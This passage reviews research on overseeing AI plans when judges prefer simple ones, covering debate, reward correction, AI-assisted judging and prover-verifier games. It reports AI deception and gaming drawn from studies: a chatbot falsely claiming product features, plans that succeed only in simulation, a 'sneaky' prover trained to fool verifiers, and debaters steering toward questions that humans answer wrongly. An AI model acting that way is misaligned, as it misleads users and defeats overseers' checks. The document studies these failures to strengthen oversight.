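The 64-unit example assumes that small parts are easy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts still depend on disputed judgments, however finely the task is split. Their example is a safety assessment that estimates how likely a new AI system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately altered model reveals about the new one. That question is short, but experts may disagree about it, and an assessment that relies on the experiment can fail if the answer is wrong.

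Existing methods assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly. In a tree of 31 nodes, if 30 are right 99% of the time and one disputed node is right 60% of the time, the whole tree is right about 44% of the time, compared with 73% if every node were right 99% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say how often that holds for safety research is an open question. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment on it.

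They also argue that the results can be hard to combine even when every part is sound. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing. A safe system passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the system passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case any system would pass them. The probability that the system is dangerous after ten passes is then about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake on any test.

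A tree can hide this problem. If the ten tests sit in different branches, no one judging a single branch sees that the others share its assumption. The person at the top could notice only if the report from each branch includes its assumptions as well as its result. Such reports are longer and less pleasant to read than "ten out of ten tests passed", and someone who likes a tidy summary will tend to accept the shorter version. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent, so comparing results in pairs, as happens in a tree that splits each task in two, can miss the connection.

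Having an AI pick the few most important studies would leave less evidence to combine, but they point out that people would then have to trust the AI's choice. As a research idea, they propose that an AI periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. Another AI would try to predict the conclusions of the full body of work from these studies, and training would reward the first AI when the predictions were accurate. The new studies would be easier for people to check. However, the reward depends on matching the original conclusions, so if all the original studies share a false assumption, new studies that repeat their error would score well.

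## Ways to correct for the preference, and their costs

A preference for simple plans distorts the judge's verdict in training, debate and nested oversight alike. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct or work around faulty verdicts, but they have mostly tested them on chat answers, fact-checking and school maths. Some of these methods were meant to correct the opposite bias, a preference for long answers. Any estimate of how well they would work against a bias toward simple plans therefore relies partly on inference.

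### Carrying the plans out

The most direct remedy is to test which plan works instead of asking evaluators which one looks better, because an evaluator's dislike of extra steps cannot affect the result of a test. Balepur and colleagues found that Planorama participants picked the more helpful plan barely more often than chance, and argue for training on feedback from real use.

Trials are noisy, though. If one plan succeeds 70% of the time and another succeeds 60% of the time, a researcher needs about 350 attempts at each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planorama had about seven attempts per plan. But training does not need a reliable result for every pair, because noise averages out over thousands of pairs. If someone tries each plan once, the better plan succeeds and the other fails 28% of the time, and the reverse happens 18% of the time, so the better plan wins 61%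 of the comparisons that produce a winner. The judges in the earlier example, who penalised extra steps, chose the better plan only 45% of the time.

Trials can still favour plans that skip precautions when failures are rare. A plan that doesn't include a backup may work 99 times in 100, so ten trials would show no failure about 90% of the time, and the plan would finish sooner than a careful one. Some plans are also too dangerous to try, and others, like the design for a city's transit system, take years to show results.

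Simulated results take fewer resources to get than real ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features for themselves. A language model played the shopper and rated the advice. When it rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. One chatbot falsely told a shopper that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. When the simulated shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value both rose. People in an online study also did better with chatbots trained with simulated outcomes.

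The method works because the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone. Simulating a plan, however, requires using the AI's output, because the plan is that output. An AI could therefore learn to write plans that succeed only in the simulation. For example, the clinic's two-step plan would succeed in a simulation that assumed the vendor's script converts every record.

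Rewarding an AI for final outcomes may also teach it a series of steps that earns a high score in a way its supervisors do not want and may not recognise. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each step separately, with a bonus for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later. Opaque strategies then earn no extra approval, so the AI has no reason to pursue them. But the reward again depends on the overseer's judgement of what will be useful, including any tendency to see a safety check as a waste of time.

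### Subtracting the effect of length

Another remedy is to adjust the verdicts statistically for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* does this for a ranking in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates how often each model would win if the answers were equally long.

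The correction made the ranking harder to manipulate. When told to be concise, one GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when told to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with one based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Human voters may also favour long answers, so agreement with them does not prove that the bias is gone.

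The method overcorrects when length or simplicity affects quality. Suppose that each extra step lowers a plan's quality by 2 points, because it is one more thing that can go wrong, and that plans also differ in merits unrelated to their number of steps. With the weights used earlier (0.1 per quality point and a penalty of 0.3 per step), each extra step lowers a plan's appeal to the judges by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the lower quality and 0.3 from bias. A researcher who has only the votes sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it is bias.

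The table compares a long plan with a rival that is six steps shorter. A positive score means that the long plan wins.

| Long plan's lead in other merits | Its real lead in quality | Score from raw votes | After adding back 0.3 per step | After adding back 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | −4 | −2.2 (right) | −0.4 (right) | +0.8 (wrong) |
| 20 points | +8 | −1.0 (wrong) | +0.8 (right) | +2.0 (right) |

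Adding back the whole 0.5 makes the good long plan win, but it also makes the bad one win. Finding the right figure, 0.3, requires an independent measure of quality, which for plans means carrying some of them out. The right figure may also vary by task. In Planorama, plans with more steps worked worse in trivia but not in maths.

Some developers appear to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A model that ignores length should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, did worse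 and sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the long correct one, so the correction had given them a simplicity bias. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) had likewise found that earlier corrections for length often went too far and hurt performance.

Fein and colleagues reduced the gap, without making the models less accurate, by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created pairs of answers designed to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness. Both methods require someone to make an answer longer without changing its quality. This is easy to verify for a maths answer but harder for a plan, because an extra step may change what happens.

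Even a correction of the right size can replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for every hundred tokens it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

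Lamparth and colleagues explain that a reward model usually relies on several superficial features at once, so an AI that can no longer raise its reward through one of them learns to use another. This shift happens only when an AI trains on the corrected reward, so developers miss it when they check a correction on a fixed set of answers, as they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. If an AI's reward no longer depended on the number of steps in a plan, the AI might learn to write shorter steps or to sound surer that the plan will work. To catch this, developers would have to examine the plans that the AI writes after training.

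### Pooling judges

Combining several people's verdicts reduces the mistakes they make independently, but it strengthens any lean they share. A majority of 11 independent judges picks the better plan about 63% of the time if each judge picks it 55% of the time, but only about 37% of the time if each picks it 45% of the time.

A panel's overall accuracy can hide a stronger preference for short plans. The judge in the debate example chose the better plan 45% of the time when it was longer and 90% of the time when it was shorter, for an overall accuracy of about 68%. A panel of 11 such judges is also right about 68% of the time, but almost all of its mistakes are in pairs where the better plan is longer. Training an AI on the panel's verdicts would therefore reward short plans more consistently than training it on one judge's.

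Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how much pooling ratings helps. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If raters had made independent mistakes and every sentence had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences mislead most people.

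Pooling judgments should help more when the judges have different weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of people and models were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two models (0.60). In Planorama's trivia questions, people penalised extra steps and models favoured them, so a mixed panel might have been roughly neutral. But in maths the models had no clear preference, so adding them would have reduced the penalty without removing it.

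AISI lists other ways of pooling ratings as open questions, including discussion before rating and giving more weight to more confident raters. Weighting by confidence could reinforce the preference for simplicity, because people may feel surest about the plan that is easiest to read.

### Giving judges AI help

AI help can improve human verdicts, but the gains depend heavily on what the judges see. Jain and colleagues first divided the work between people and an AI fact-checker that searched the web. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common answer and used the share of runs that gave it as the confidence score. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided those sentences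 and the AI decided the rest.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the harder sentences, each with a separate group of people. The only one that clearly improved accuracy showed search results and quotations from web pages but no conclusion. When the AI also gave its reasoning and verdict, people did better when the AI was right but were misled when it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding majority votes from people who had this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

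By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the harder sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

For the clinic, the useful kind of help would be the sentence about skipped records from the vendor's manual, with no opinion on which plan is better. In the noisy-evaluation model, this raises λ for the complicated plan because the judge learns more about its real value. But someone still has to read the help, and the judges in this study were checking single sentences, not whole plans.

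In October 2026, Shi and colleagues, whose research group overlaps with that of the earlier study, found less benefit on a wider range of safety tasks. When the AI was wrong, human committees were right about 36% of the time without help and 21% or 22% of the time with it, depending on the kind of help. Assisted committees did better when the AI was right, so average accuracy hardly changed, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight. Sending each question to whichever of the two seemed more reliable gained nothing on average over 260 configurations.

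If the AI helper favours plans with more steps, its advice might offset people's preference for fewer. People might also simply adopt its preference.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found no overall benefit from simple forms of help. They first re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered wrongly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the chatbot. This strategy produces a good score without detecting the chatbot's errors.

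In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, learned that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

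After doing research, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who reviewed the twelve questions the model got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research would have pointed a layperson towards the right answer.

The experiment concerned confidence in an AI's answer, not a preference for simplicity, but the same habit could affect people who judge plans. An evaluator who prefers the two-step plan may check it, miss a flaw that only shows up in a manual they did not think to open, and become more confident in the plan. Help would have to direct the evaluator's attention to the reasons the preferred plan might fail.

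### Training AIs to write checkable output

If judges avoid complicated plans because they are hard to assess, developers could train AIs to write plans that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this approach on school maths. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. The prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in half of the training, and for wrong solutions that convinced it in the other half, when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

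When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After training with the verifier, the prover's solutions were as easy for contractors to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. But it got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the model trained with the verifier and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

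The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The training also created a model that was good at deception. Contractors became worse at spotting its errors as training went on, although this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

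Kim and Lee used two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. One learned to solve the problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier could check them, without changing the final answers. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with a method similar to the 2024 method. The researchers used small, older models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

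They observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, which would suit a judge who dislikes length. A rewritten maths solution counts as faithful if it reaches the same answer, but a plan has no single answer to compare. A rewritten plan could therefore reach the same stated goal while leaving out something the agent will do, which would repeat the problem of plans that only look simple.

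Even an unbiased judge has reason to prefer plans that can be checked. Suppose a complicated plan is worth 15 points more than a simple one if it is sound, and 1,000 points less if it hides a serious flaw. A supervisor who cannot check the complicated plan should refuse it whenever the chance of such a flaw is above about 1.5% (15 / 1,015). The chance may well be higher if the AI gains from hiding flaws. Refusing plans that cannot be checked also removes the incentive to make them obscure, much as *MONA* removes the incentive for strategies that an overseer would not understand. The drawback is that some sound plans are refused too, just as prover-estimator debate rejects some true but fragile arguments.

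This argument supports preferring plans that are easy to check, not plans with few steps. In the clinic example, a supervisor who follows the policy will choose the five-step plan over the two-step one. The policy is harder to justify when mistakes are easy to undo or when nobody can check any of the plans that would solve an important problem.

### Letting a debater overrule some human answers

The last remedy is to design the oversight method to tolerate some wrong human verdicts. In May 2025, Hilton and Irving of UK AISI proposed a version of debate that does this. One AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. As in other forms of debate, people answer only small questions at the end of each line of argument. Hilton and Irving assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of these questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

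Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all the questions people might face. Whenever a person answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with his own. If both AIs play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of human errors within that limit.

Suppose people might face 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a chain of five answers, Bob can win by overruling one of them. If her case only needs most of 500 separate test results to be right, she still wins after Bob overrules 100. The method therefore favours arguments with plenty of independent support, including long ones.

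A rule covering every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest making a frozen copy of Bob and asking it whether to overrule each question, resetting the copy every time. Developers could test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not overrule too many.

The limit of ε is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. That set could be the questions people normally face or the questions that arise in debates between trained AIs, and the two may be very different. Hilton and Irving point out this problem, and a simplicity bias makes it worse because the errors are concentrated where a complicated plan is better than a simple one.

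Suppose that 2% of ordinary questions involve such plans, and that people get half of those wrong and everything else right. Their overall error rate is then 1%, so an ε of 1% looks safe. But an AI defending a thin plan gains from steering debates towards these questions, and training will teach it to do so. If they come to make up 60% of the questions in debates, people will be wrong 30% of the time.

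If developers measure ε, the share of answers Bob can overrule, against the questions in debates, he may be able to overrule only 1% of answers when 30% are wrong. A dishonest Alice can then win using the wrong answers that remain. Raising ε to 30% would protect against this, but it would also let Bob defeat most true claims.

Measuring ε against ordinary questions lets Bob overrule every mistaken answer, since the mistakes make up only 1% of them, but he can also overrule correct answers. A commenter on the proposal noted that the questions relevant to any single debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob could then overrule every answer Alice needs, and she could win only with a case that does not depend on human answers. This is safe because false claims lose, but honest arguments for complicated plans also lose.

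Another commenter asked how anyone could verify ε when no one knows the right answers. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which bases ε on the system's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong. Either way, a single figure for all questions would hide a simplicity bias, so developers would need to estimate the error rate separately for comparisons in which the better plan is the more complicated one.
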